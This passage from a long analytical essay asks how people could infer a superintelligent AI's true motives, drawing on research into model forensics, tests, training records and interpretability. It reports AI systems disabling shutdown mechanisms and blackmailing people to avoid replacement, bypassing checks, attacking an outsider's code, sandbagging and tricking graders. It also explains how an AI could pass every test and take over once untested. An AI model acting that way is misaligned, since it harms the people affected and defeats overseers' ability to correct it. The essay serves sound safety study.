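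Mazeika and colleagues did something similar on purpose. They trained a small model on more than 10,000 of their forced choices so that its answers matched the votes of a simulated assembly of American citizens. They report that this reduced the model's political bias and carried over to new scenarios. But they judged the training by asking more questions of the same form, and no one could tell from the answers alone whether it had changed what the model would do or only what it said.

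A model's denial that it has preferences has the same weakness as a claim that it does. Claude gave neutral answers to general questions but took sides in many of the concrete scenarios, so Gu and colleagues suspect that its neutrality came from training to avoid commitments that might attract criticism. If so, the neutral answers were weak evidence that it had no preferences.

We believe people's reports of what they want partly because we have been able to check so many of them. If a friend says she likes olives, we can see whether she eats them. We also know she is built much as we are, so we have some idea of what liking olives involves. With an AI, we have to build a comparable record one subject at a time. A hospital could use Yamin and colleagues' results to judge how far to trust a model's account of its own diagnoses, but those results wouldn't help anyone judge whether to believe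 the same model when it says it doesn't mind being switched off.

An AI's honesty about things we can check is also weak evidence that it is honest about things we can't. CelestAI avoided lying so that people would keep trusting it, which gave it no reason to be truthful when nobody could catch it lying.

### What a superintelligence's word is worth

Suppose the uploads ask why they are there, and the AI answers that it wanted them to have good lives. To use invented numbers, an AI that satisfies preferences might say this with probability 0.95. An AI that wants hardware but isn't allowed to end a mind might say it with probability 0.9, because contented uploads cause less trouble. The first AI is less than 1.1 times as likely as the second to give this answer, so hearing it should hardly affect what the uploads believe.

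An unwelcome answer could be stronger evidence than a welcome one. Suppose the AI says that it never wanted the uploads and keeps them only because of a ban. We might give this answer a probability of 0.2 if the AI wants hardware and 0.01 if it satisfies preferences, so the answer would favour the first hypothesis by 20 to one. But a superintelligence could anticipate this reasoning and admit to indifference to hide that it is keeping the uploads for a customer.

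The AI could also be sincere but wrong about what it prefers. GPT-4.1 left out what had changed its choice for Kate, but it need not have been trying to deceive anyone. A superintelligence could presumably study itself much more thoroughly, and results from today's models are slightly encouraging. When Mahajan and colleagues let models decline to compare values but made them choose in the dilemmas, the more capable models' stated values matched their choices better. But researchers catch today's models in contradictions partly because the models are not good at avoiding them. A superintelligence that wanted to mislead people could make its conduct match its words wherever doing so would barely hinder its goals.

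If the AI said that it wanted nothing, the uploads would have to ask whether an early developer had trained it to say that. If so, it might still deny having wants while it rebuilt the galaxy.

The AI's answers would be most useful to the uploads if they could be checked against other evidence. "I wanted you to be happy" gives the uploads very little to check. If the AI says it was carrying out an order, they could look for whoever gave the order and for a copy of it, which may still exist.

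## Testing a motive by changing the situation

If the AI says that it uploaded everyone on somebody's orders, the most direct check would be to have that person withdraw the order and see whether the AI stops. Nobody can arrange that with a machine that already controls the world, but researchers run similar tests on language models because the right safeguard depends on the motive. Suppose a company finds that its AI has deleted the code that monitors it. If the AI was only trying to speed up a slow program, requiring a person to approve each deletion should prevent a repeat. If it was trying to escape supervision, it will look for a way around that requirement, and the company will need a stronger and more expensive safeguard.

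Kroiz, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, call this kind of investigation model forensics. They class a harmful action as misalignment if the AI knew it went against the user's intentions, and as a mistake if the AI did not realise this. We therefore have to work out what the AI knew about the user's wishes, whereas the formal definitions of intention required us to work out which results it was aiming at. An AI could plan a disaster in detail and still have made only a mistake under this definition, if it sincerely thought the user had asked for it.

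They are more cautious about what a motive is. A language model might hold a belief at one point in its text but not at another, or one part of the network might produce an action while another part registers disapproval. They therefore define a motive as any simple factor that helps explain a model's behaviour across many different contexts. Laziness would be a motive if it predicted that a model would take shortcuts in programming, essays and arithmetic. This is close to Dennett's view of desire, and it has the same consequence for our sixth explanation. A learned habit of uploading people would count as a motive if we could describe it simply and it persisted in new situations.

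### From written reasoning to an experiment

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and investigators start by reading it. The same team's paper, *Model Incrimination*, treats this reasoning as a good source of hypotheses but not always an accurate account of what drove the model. The investigators then change one feature of the situation, run the model again and see whether its behaviour changes as each hypothesis predicts. Because they can't observe the true motive directly, they trust a conclusion only when several experiments with different weaknesses support it.

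Kroiz and colleagues describe a practice case in which two AIs appear to do the same wrong thing. Each has to pay a friend back $500, and each record shows the money going to an account whose name differs from the friend's by one letter. The first AI had instructions to divert the money. The second paid its friend correctly, but the researchers then changed the spelling throughout its record, so it seems to have paid the wrong account in good faith. If we continued both records by showing each AI the friend's real address, we would expect the second to try to get the money back and the first to leave the payment as it is.

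An investigator can also put the model back in the same situation hundreds of times. Repetition matters because most of these behaviours occur only some of the time. If a model misbehaves in 13 runs out of 100 before a change and in 8 out of 100 after it, chance could easily explain the drop. If the figures are 130 and 80 out of 1,000, chance almost certainly doesn't explain it. Investigators can rerun an incident only if someone saved the model's messages and the files it was working on. Any outside websites may have changed since then, so investigators sometimes have another language model imitate the sites' replies.

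It is hard to change just one part of a situation. Suppose a model cheats whenever it has either a tight deadline or a very hard problem, and today it has both. If we remove the deadline, it still cheats, and we may wrongly conclude that deadlines don't matter. We might also fail to remove the deadline completely, because it still appears in a calendar elsewhere in the files. Or removing it might make the job look less important, and we might mistake the effect of that change for the effect of the deadline.

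### Kimi K2 Thinking and the tedious repairs

In one of the team's cases, Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had to set up an automatic check on a collection of code and then save a small new file there. The check looks for type errors, where a program treats one kind of data as another, such as a word where there should be a number. The code already contained a great many type errors, so the check blocked the new file. The model could repair all the errors first or bypass the check, which its instructions did not allow.

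The model bypassed the check in 13% of runs. In its reasoning, it often remarked that the repairs would be a lot of work, and it sometimes claimed that its own approach was more proper than the user's. Kroiz and colleagues tested three explanations for this behavior.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| The model wanted to avoid the work | With fewer errors to repair, it goes round the check less often, and the rate falls smoothly | The rate fell smoothly |
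| It thought it wasn't supposed to repair the errors | Asked about the same situation as an outsider, it sometimes advises leaving the errors alone | It never gave this advice |
| It knew the developer would disapprove | After going round the check, it more often picks a narrow review that would miss what it did | It did not pick the narrow review more often |

They conclude that the laziness is real and that they have no substantial evidence of misalignment. The first conclusion is fairly convincing. More errors also make the job harder, so a model that gave up because it couldn't do it would show the same smooth fall. But we would then expect more references to difficulty than to effort in its reasoning. Wang and colleagues' finding that models tend to pick the shorter of two tedious tasks also makes a motive that holds across contexts more plausible.

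The second part is much less secure, as Kroiz and colleagues acknowledge. The model may have guessed that the choice of review was a test, or found it confusing. It may also have known that the developer would disapprove but been unwilling to hide what it had done, just as people who cross an empty road at a red light know the rule but don't hide that they're breaking it. The team's definition of misalignment requires only that the AI knew the developer would disapprove and went ahead anyway, so the lack of a cover-up doesn't rule it out. A model that calls its approach more proper than the user's has apparently noticed that the user wanted something else, although it may have expected the user to be pleased with the result.

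They therefore advise investigators to change their minds very little when a prediction fails, unless they have good reason to think the experiment would have worked if the hypothesis were true. For example, investigators could give the same choice of review to a model they had trained to hide its shortcuts. If that model picked the narrow review, Kimi's failure to pick it would be much stronger evidence against the hypothesis.

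### First readings that did not hold up

In one widely discussed experiment, some models disabled a shutdown mechanism they came across while solving maths problems, even when their instructions said to allow themselves to be shut down. This looked like a wish to survive. According to Kroiz and colleagues, Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that the instructions left it unclear whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When the researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction came first, the models stopped disabling the mechanism.

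This rules out a strong wish to survive, since an AI that cared about survival above all would have resisted the clearer instruction too. A weak wish is harder to rule out, because an AI that cared a little about survival and much more about obedience might resist only when its instructions were vague.

In another experiment, models that learned that somebody planned to delete or replace them sometimes blackmailed that person by threatening to reveal their secrets. Hopman and colleagues noticed that the instructions told the model to consider what its situation meant for its ability to continue pursuing its goals. Claude Opus 4.1 resorted to blackmail in 86% of runs with that instruction and 18% without it. Macar and colleagues separately found that sentences about self-preservation in a model's reasoning had almost no effect on how often it blackmailed someone.

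Most of the blackmail therefore depended on a reminder that people had written into the test. But the reminder didn't mention blackmail, and nearly one run in five ended in blackmail without it. A reminder can also bring out an existing motive, as a letter from the bank may prompt someone to check a debt they were already worried about. The experiment shows that the reminder had a large effect, but not which motive it worked through. Macar and colleagues' result is better evidence against self-preservation, as long as the written sentences reflect the considerations that actually affect the model's choice. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing such behaviour in its original blackmail tests.

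Kroiz and colleagues list ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a more innocent cause. In one, DeepSeek R1 did badly on a maths test after reading that a high score would affect how people used it. The model had often taken the document as an instruction to underperform, though it looked as if it was hiding its ability. The team collected these cases to show that such causes exist, so we can't use the list to estimate how common they are.

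### When the innocent explanation fails

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, was evaluating the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5 when the model tried to plant harmful code in a software project that belonged to a real person with no connection to the test. In its reasoning, the model described the people it was targeting as simulated characters. That suggests the model made an innocent mistake and did not know its target was a real person.

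If this explanation were right, better information should have prevented the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* by reconstructing the incident with simulated replies. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers stopped the record just before the attack and added up to 16 facts at a time to the summary, suggesting or stating that the project's owner was a real person outside the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the owner.

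With about four additions, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to answer that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. With a further section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The model's arguments that the owner was simulated also erred in a consistent direction. For example, it found a file of instructions for AI coding assistants in the project and inferred that an AI ran the project. A human who uses such assistants would keep the same file, so the file isn't evidence for either explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 types of clearly invalid argument, and every one supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable models from the same company, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.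 The researchers infer that the model engaged in motivated reasoning, meaning that the conclusion it needed shaped how it read the evidence, and that its motive was probably to complete its task.

It is hard to tell whether this is misalignment or a mistake. When asked, the model answered correctly that the attack would do harm, but while working it often argued that the attack was harmless or didn't consider the question. Similarly, a man who leaves his bank statements unopened so that he can keep spending could truthfully say he didn't know his balance, but we wouldn't call his overdraft an accident. A language model might also, as Kroiz and colleagues suggest, hold a belief when it answers a question and lack it when it acts.

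The reconstruction was a simulation, and if Mythos 5 suspected this, its conduct there is weaker evidence of what it would do to a real person. But the original attack was on a real person, and the model's answers to direct questions suggest that it often believed the person in the reconstruction was real too.

Other models have also carried on after being corrected. *Why do models task game* describes models that overrode explicit instructions to undo their work, and that kept improving a piece of code after being told that nobody needed it any more. Confusion about the instructions hardly explains this. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI attacked the company Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the reason agents most often gave for joining in was to learn how an automatic scorer worked so that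 they could trick it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who investigated for the research organisations METR and Redwood, spent six days in total at OpenAI's premises and saw records almost entirely from a single week.

### Good behaviour for the wrong reasons

We can misread the motive for restraint as easily as the motive for harm. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking tests in which they could go beyond their task and attack an outsider. Mythos 5 tried to deliver an attack in 60% of runs, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. But GPT-5.5's reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as the difficulty of getting access, while Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task. If the researchers removed the obstacles, we would expect GPT-5.5 to attack more often and Opus 5.5 to behave as before.

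*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* gives a simple formula for one part of this problem. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) consider a model that can protect a goal only by doing some harm. In each run it may do the harm, refuse and lose the goal, or never get as far as deciding. Then

rate of harm = (share of runs that reach a decision) × (share of those decisions that are harmful)

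A model that does harm in 10% of runs may have reached a decision every time and refused in nine runs out of ten, or it may have reached a decision in only one run out of eight and chosen harm in 80% of those. The second model is far more dangerous because it will do more harm as soon as it gets better at finishing tasks. When Jaipersaud and Creager had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct work in a simulated office, its rate of harm was low mostly because of runs in which it never reached a decision.

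The researchers also varied the stakes. They had the model compare goals by importance and harms by severity, then used its answers to predict whether it would do a given harm to protect a given goal. The model was more willing to do harm when the goal was more important or the harm less severe, and importance and severity together explained over half of the variation in a held-out set of choices. An AI under an absolute ban would refuse however important the goal was, so this model's choices look more like a trade-off. However, the choices were hypothetical, with the model answering by a single letter, and the study covers only one model.

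### An AI that knows when it is being tested

All these experiments assume that the AI behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. That assumption makes Opus 5.5's perfect score hard to interpret. The newer Anthropic models misbehaved less than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that somebody was testing their values. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better values and how much from recognising the test. Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. Kroiz and colleagues mention Gemini models that worked out which bad action a test was meant to detect and deliberately took it.

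Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that for some AIs no number of tests of this kind would be enough. Let θ stand for the type of AI we are dealing with, and z for whatever clues it has about whether this is a test. The tester sees a record of situations o₁, o₂ and so on, and of the actions a₁, a₂ and so on that the AI took in them. The probability of the record is

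P(record | θ) = Σ P(z | test) × ∏ P(oᵢ | earlier steps) × π_θ(aᵢ | earlier steps, oᵢ, z)

where the sum runs over all possible clues and the product over all the steps. The AI's type enters only through its policy π_θ. If two types act alike in every situation that the tests include, given every clue that the tests provide, each factor is the same for both. Every possible record is then equally probable under either type, and no way of analysing the records can tell them apart. Any set of tests is finite, so there are always other situations in which the two could differ.

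Suppose a loyal AI leaves people in charge whether or not it is being tested, while a patient AI leaves them in charge during tests and takes over when it really can. We start with a 10% probability that our AI is the patient one, and it passes 1,000 tests. Both types were certain to pass every test, so the probability is still 10%. If the patient AI instead had a 1% chance of failing to recognise each test, and tried to take over whenever that happened, it would have had about a 0.00004 chance of passing all 1,000. The probability that ours is the patient one would then fall to about one in 200,000.

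The theorem doesn't say that patient AIs are common, and its conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumption that the two types act alike in every test. But it matters in practice because such an AI is easy to make. Santos-Grueiro used ordinary training methods to produce a small language model that complied when there were explicit signs of an evaluation and behaved differently in equivalent situations without them.

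He also imagines an agent that has to cross a lava field by bridge. In all 1,000 test layouts the bridge has blue guardrails, but outside the tests it has them only half the time. One agent avoids the lava with or without guardrails. Another steers by the guardrails and blunders when they are missing. A third takes missing guardrails as a sign that the test is over and chooses a risky shortcut. All three pass every test, so the tests can't distinguish a future mistake from future disobedience either.

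Testers can reduce the problem by making tests harder to recognise. Santos-Grueiro shows that

V ≤ √(2I)

where V is the largest difference there can be between the probability of any kind of action in tests and its probability outside them. I measures how much the AI's clues reveal about which of the two it is in, when both are equally likely beforehand. If an AI can do no better than guess correctly 55% of the time, I is about 0.005, and V is at most 0.10. An AI that never takes over in tests would then do so at most 10% of the time outside them. If it can guess correctly 90% of the time, the limit rises to 0.86, which leaves room for an almost complete change of behaviour.

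A patient AI can behave well whenever it has any doubt about whether it is being tested, and wait for a situation that no tester could have staged. Until then it is harmless, and people benefit from its caution. But control of the whole planet is about the hardest situation for a tester to fake, so the AI's behaviour may first change when it has that control.

### Whether an AI in control would still pretend

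An AI that people can switch off has a reason to hide any motive they would dislike. Once nobody can oppose it, that reason disappears, and its behavior seems likely to become a better guide to what it wants.

Suppose the AI would gain 1 unit by neglecting the uploads and would lose 1,000 if somebody caught and punished it. It does better by pretending to care about them as long as it thinks the chance of being caught and punished is more than about one in a thousand. Before it takes over, that chance is high because its developers are watching. Afterwards, no human can punish it, but it may still suspect that the takeover is another test, run in a simulation, or that it will one day meet an equal who cares how it treated people.

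The more of its resources the AI must use to fake kindness, the more strongly it must suspect a judge for the pretence to be worthwhile. Greenblatt estimates that keeping humans only as uploads might use about a trillionth of what the AI will eventually control. If the AI could lose everything to a disapproving judge, a one in a trillion suspicion would be enough to justify this. To justify giving the uploads a tenth of all its hardware as a pretence, it would need to put the chance of such a judge at roughly one in ten. The uploads therefore learn little about the AI's motives from the fact that it still runs them. They learn rather more if it keeps devoting a large share of its resources to them after they have lost the power to demand it.

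People who remember the time before the takeover have seen a natural experiment in which they lost all their power. If the AI then became careless about their comfort, its earlier care was probably for show. If nothing changed, some forms of pretence become less likely, but an AI that keeps humans for trade would still have an audience to pretend for, only a different one. A ban on ending minds would also apply no matter who is in charge, so an AI that wants matter and energy but is bound by the ban might go on exactly as before.

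We might also expect the AI to speak more freely, because it has less to gain from lying to people who can't act on the truth. But it also has less to gain from telling them the truth, so if it doesn't care what the uploads believe, it might give whatever answer ends the conversation soonest.

### Tests that the uploads could run

Kroiz and colleagues believe their method can work on powerful AIs but not on a superintelligence. They think a weaker investigator can learn a lot about a stronger agent by watching it in many altered situations, as long as the investigator controls them. The uploads don't have that control. They can't return the AI to an earlier moment and run it again, and the AI would notice any test while they were still planning it.

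Investigators studying a superintelligent AI would probably lack its written reasoning, which is a good source of hypotheses. Claude Opus 4.5 once made up search results after researchers had planted false and damaging claims about Anthropic in the real ones. Without its reasoning, the investigators might have kept testing different kinds of dishonesty. They learned from the reasoning that the model took the planted text for an attempt to hijack it, and that training had taught it to ignore such attempts. A superintelligent AI's reasons could be much further from anything a human would think to test.

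The uploads could still test the AI's motive by varying their requests. To find out whether it is keeping them for a buyer, they might ask it to blur the memories that a collector would pay most for. An AI that satisfied preferences would agree, while a trader would have a reason to refuse, because the uploads would be worth less. But a trader could also agree and keep a copy of each mind from the day before without the uploads knowing.

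A better test would require the AI to use as many resources to fake a pass as to pass sincerely. The uploads could go back to the mathematical problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, and make them harder each time until the AI refuses. The point at which it refused would show roughly how much hardware it would give up at their request. As before, this works only if the AI leaves their minds alone, and they wouldn't learn from it why the AI had been so generous.

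The most informative changes might be ones that the uploads would rather not make. To find out whether only a ban protects them, someone would have to lift the ban, or at least show the AI a loophole. To find out whether the AI keeps them for trade, someone could convince it that no buyer will ever come. Researchers can run such tests on a language model because the potential victims are simulated and the researchers can stop the program. If the uploads ran them and the result was bad, the uploads themselves would suffer.

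## What training history and internal workings add

The uploads could learn about the AI's motives without provoking it if they had its training records or could examine the internal workings that produce its choices. In the story, Hanna wrote down CelestAI's goal, so her notes would be nearly conclusive evidence of what it wants. Today's developers rarely have such notes. They build a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, and a training procedure changes those numbers until the network does well. Developers don't choose the numbers individually and can't simply read the network's aims from them.

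In reinforcement learning, the network acts, another program gives the result a score called the reward, and the training procedure changes the network's numbers to make actions that led to a high score more likely. An observer could therefore learn from the training records exactly what earned a reward, but this would not establish that the AI wants the same thing.

### The right reward and the wrong goal

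That conclusion can fail even in a simple video game, as Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In CoinRun, a figure starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the agent learned to get there reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level, still dodging enemies competently.

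The agent's skill carried over to the new levels, but the goal it had learned was apparently "go right" instead of "get the coin". Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization and produced it in other games too.

| Training | What earned the reward | What the agent did in altered levels |
|---|---|---|
| Mazes with cheese always in the top right corner | Reaching the cheese | Went to the top right corner |
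| Mazes with a yellow line in a random place | Reaching the line | Usually chose a yellow gem over a red line |
| Mazes with twice as many chests as keys | Opening chests with keys | Collected all the keys, though half of them were useless |

An agent that ignores coins will still bump into many of them. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive. Someone who only counted coins could wrongly conclude that the agent wanted them.

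Training records help here because they show how varied the training was. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of each level could find them anywhere. Records showing that the coin never moved are consistent with either goal, but if it moved often, an agent that only went right would have scored badly, and training would probably have corrected it.

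Suppose developers train an AI to make people content, and in every training scenario the contented people are the uploaded ones. Training would then reinforce a liking for uploads as much as a liking for contentment. Amin and Singh could separate such goals by moving the walls of a maze, but no training scenario here separated the two. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour goals that are simpler or that provide more frequent feedback. Counting uploads is simpler than judging whether people are content, so the AI may end up wanting uploads whether or not they are content.

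"Go right" may sound more like a habit than a goal. To tell the two apart, Langosco and colleagues compare how well each explains the path that a system takes:

p_agent(path) = Σ p(path | R) × η(R)

p_device(path) = Σ p(path | d) × η(d)

The first sum runs over the reward functions R the system might be pursuing, and the second over the fixed rules d it might be following. η is the prior probability the observer assigns to each of them. In a small grid, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a system was pursuing a goal when it walked to the square where its target used to be. The probability was 0.07 for a system that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. By this standard, an AI would be pursuing a goal if it found new ways to upload people on unfamiliar planets, and following a habit if it repeated its old methods where they no longer worked. But the calculation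 becomes impractical in large environments, and the result depends on which rewards and rules the observer included.

### Whether an AI comes to want the reward itself

Sometimes the reward is at fault. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes language models that earn some of their reward for putting an answer in the required format. If the problems are too hard for them, they learn the format but still give wrong answers. An observer with the training records could spot this, because the records would include the reward for formatting.

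Whether or not the reward is faulty, it can shape a system without becoming the system's aim, as Alex Turner argued in 2022. The training procedure uses the reward to strengthen whatever the network has just done. This works even if the network has no concept of a reward, and the CoinRun agent, for instance, doesn't need one.

Language models are different in one respect, because they have read about how developers train language models and can reason about the grader, the program that scores their work. A model that pursues the grader's approval behaves just like one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what they intend. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles and memos implying, for example, that the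 grader prefers single quotation marks in code while users prefer double ones. They trained a second copy on documents that implied the reverse, and compared how the two copies wrote code. Their measure is

Δ = logit R₁ − logit R₂, where logit R = ln(R / (1 − R))

R₁ is how often one copy takes an action when it believes the grader favours that action and the users don't. R₂ is how often the other copy takes the same action when it believes the users favour it and the grader doesn't. A positive Δ means the model sides with the grader over the users.

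For the method to work, the two authorities' preferences have to conflict. In early trials, the researchers changed the model's beliefs about one authority at a time. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain style, inferred that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style. Once the documents set two authorities against each other, the method correctly identified whom each of three specially trained models was trying to please on short programming tasks.

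The researchers then studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved partway through a capabilities training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise of honesty and completing its task. An earlier version broke the promise 40% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded completion and 24% if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A late version did so 87% and 9% of the time, respectively. By the formula above, Δ rose from about 0.7 to 4.2. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift toward the behaviour it believed the grader rewarded from 33 to 86 percentage points.

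Turner claimed only that reward need not become the aim, so this doesn't refute his argument. But more training made o3 pay more attention to what it thought would earn a reward, sometimes at the expense of what its developers wanted. We can't assume that a finished product would do the same, because these versions had no safety training and most of the tests involved code. Højmark and colleagues also saw models recognise the setup as a test and choose whatever they thought the testers hoped to see. The measure doesn't show whether a model wants approval for its own sake or seeks it to avoid being modified.

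An AI that wanted approval for its own sake might, after seizing the grader, upload everyone because an old scoring program gave points for uploads. It would resemble an AI carrying out an instruction, except that it would stop the uploads as soon as it found an easier way to raise the score.

### What it takes to find a goal in a network

If an investigator reports finding a network's goal inside it, the network must at least represent whatever she has found. Researchers look for representations with probes, small programs trained to read a particular fact from the numbers a network computes. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), probes recovered a language model's representation of its own location and its goal's location, along with several of the moves it was planning.

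But an AI can represent an outcome without wanting it, just as a chess player can represent her opponent's plan without sharing it. For example, an AI that kept humans for trade would need a detailed picture of contented uploads if its customers wanted such uploads.

The representation must therefore also cause the AI's choices. Investigators can test this by steering, which means strengthening or suppressing the representation while the network runs. Højmark and colleagues report that when Anthropic steered Claude Fable 5 against the model's representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. This is better evidence than a probe can give, because it shows that the representation affects what the model does.

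The CoinRun agent shows how an unsteered representation can mislead. The agent had an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated how much reward each position would lead to. The actor had learned from these estimates, which makes the critic a natural place to look for the agent's goal. The critic gave the highest values to positions beside the end wall, whether or not there was a coin. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the actor ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, leaving behind the positions that the critic rated highest. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

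The permeable wall also shows why the causal link has to hold in new situations. In the original levels, running right always ended with stopping at the wall. A representation that guides an AI only in familiar surroundings may be part of a habit, and the uploads can learn little from it about what will happen when the surroundings change.

Even a representation that passes these tests might belong to an instrumental goal. To check, an investigator could suppress the AI's expectation that uploads will bring it anything else, such as computing capacity or a sale. If the AI then lost interest in uploads, it had wanted them as a means to something else. This is the test that Ward and colleagues use to define intention, applied inside the network.

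*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) discusses a formal definition of a goal that, like Dennett's view of desire, depends only on how well the goal predicts a system's actions, so applying it doesn't require looking inside the system. In the paper's example, a mouse in a grid may or may not be after cheese. If the cheese is always in the same corner, "it wants the cheese" and "it wants the corner" predict the mouse's actions equally well. According to the paper, such ambiguities probably can't be resolved easily. Internal evidence could at least show which of the two the mouse is tracking, and so where it will go if someone moves the cheese.

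### Audits of planted goals

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether investigators could find a model's hidden goal. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model on documents about supposed flaws in the programs that score models' answers, such as giving recipes higher marks if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws and conceal this. The model also exploited flaws that training had never rewarded it for exploiting, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores rather than a list of tricks.

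Four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim. The three teams with access to the network and its training data found the aim. Their methods included unusual prompts, searches of the training data, and sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into features that a person can often recognise. The fourth team could only send the model messages, and it did not find the aim. More access evidently helped, but one contest among four teams can't show which kind of access mattered most.

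Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger test, *AuditBench*, from 56 versions of the model Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests or encouraging users to become attached to it. An AI investigator questioned each version, usually with one extra tool, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
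|---|---|
| None, only ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Have the model continue a piece of raw text | 58.0% |
| Have the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Write the opening words of the model's answer for it | 51.6% |
| Steer the network towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools used a second AI to prepare a wide range of prompts. Tools that examined the network's internal workings did less well overall, though they sometimes helped. With ordinary chat, the investigator discovered one model's bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 attempts. It succeeded in 8 of 16 when a sparse autoencoder pointed it towards features about AI governance, and in 15 of 16 when it had the model continue raw text.

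Steering models towards honesty made matters worse because they often confessed to faults they didn't have, which sent the investigator after false leads. The investigator also missed good evidence. In one case, the autoencoder showed features about the formats of programming problems, which were directly relevant to the hidden behaviour of faking solutions to coding tests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. An investigator therefore needs the right hypothesis as well as the right tool, and the right hypothesis would be harder to think of for an AI whose aims no human shares.

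Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise by themselves. A short, narrow course of extra training changes a small and fairly readable part of the network, while an unplanned motive may be spread throughout it. Success also depended on how the behaviour was planted. Investigators succeeded 51.3% of the time on average with one combination of training methods, in which models learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and 22.2% with another, in which models learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. Marks and colleagues had also used documents, so their model may have been a relatively easy target.

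Some evidence concerns motives that nobody planted. Højmark and colleagues report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs in around 5% of sampled training episodes that the model was thinking about a grader, even when neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. But the researchers already knew that a model in training might think about graders, so they had a much better idea of what to look for than anyone inspecting a superintelligence would have.

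### Whether language models have anything to find

In *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction*, Iceman objects that his own story describes the wrong kind of machine. When he wrote it, people expected AIs to reason in symbols and to maximise a utility function, which does the same job as our reward function. Such an AI searches for the plan with the highest utility, a step programmers call argmax. Iceman points out that a language model, which was built to predict the next piece of a text, has no such machinery.

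He is right about the design, but the task a system trains on doesn't determine what it ends up computing. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares language models to the brain. According to the theory of predictive coding, the brain organises itself by constantly predicting what the senses will report next. This builds a model of the world, which people use to make plans. The comparison answers only part of the objection, because a model of the world doesn't supply a goal.

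Reinforcement on long tasks could supply one, since it rewards a whole series of actions for the result. Newer models already take steps that make sense only as part of a plan. According to Højmark and colleagues, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its early submissions for a task to learn about the secret tests that would decide its score. A model that reasons in writing can also list and compare several plans, so it can rank them even if no single component of the network was built to do so.

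*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* gives a reason to expect more of this in a superintelligence. An AI that goes beyond human knowledge will come up with many new ideas and strategies, and something must select the ones worth keeping, because errors would build up if the AI kept whatever seemed right. This is a good argument for some selection mechanism, but a mechanism can pick out sound ideas without ranking whole worlds by how much the AI likes them.

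Iceman's objection is therefore stronger against the idea that an AI's goal is written in one place than against the idea that such systems pursue outcomes. It also leaves room for an AI with many partial aims and no overall ranking. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* raises this possibility about AIs that seek power, whose behavior might come from a single motive or from a jumble of rules of thumb. An AI guided by such a jumble might upload everyone because of a rule it learned on one sort of task, and treat them well or badly because of a different rule. We could then explain each thing it did without finding any sense in which it wanted the world as a whole.

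### The network and the character it plays

A language model's preferences may also belong to a character it is playing. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, suggest describing a chatbot's behaviour as role-play, so that we can use familiar words such as "deceives" without crediting the network with human characteristics it lacks. An actor who plays Macbeth doesn't want to be king of Scotland. If a network played Princess Celestia and said it loved its ponies, we would learn what Celestia is like, but not necessarily what the network would do in another role.

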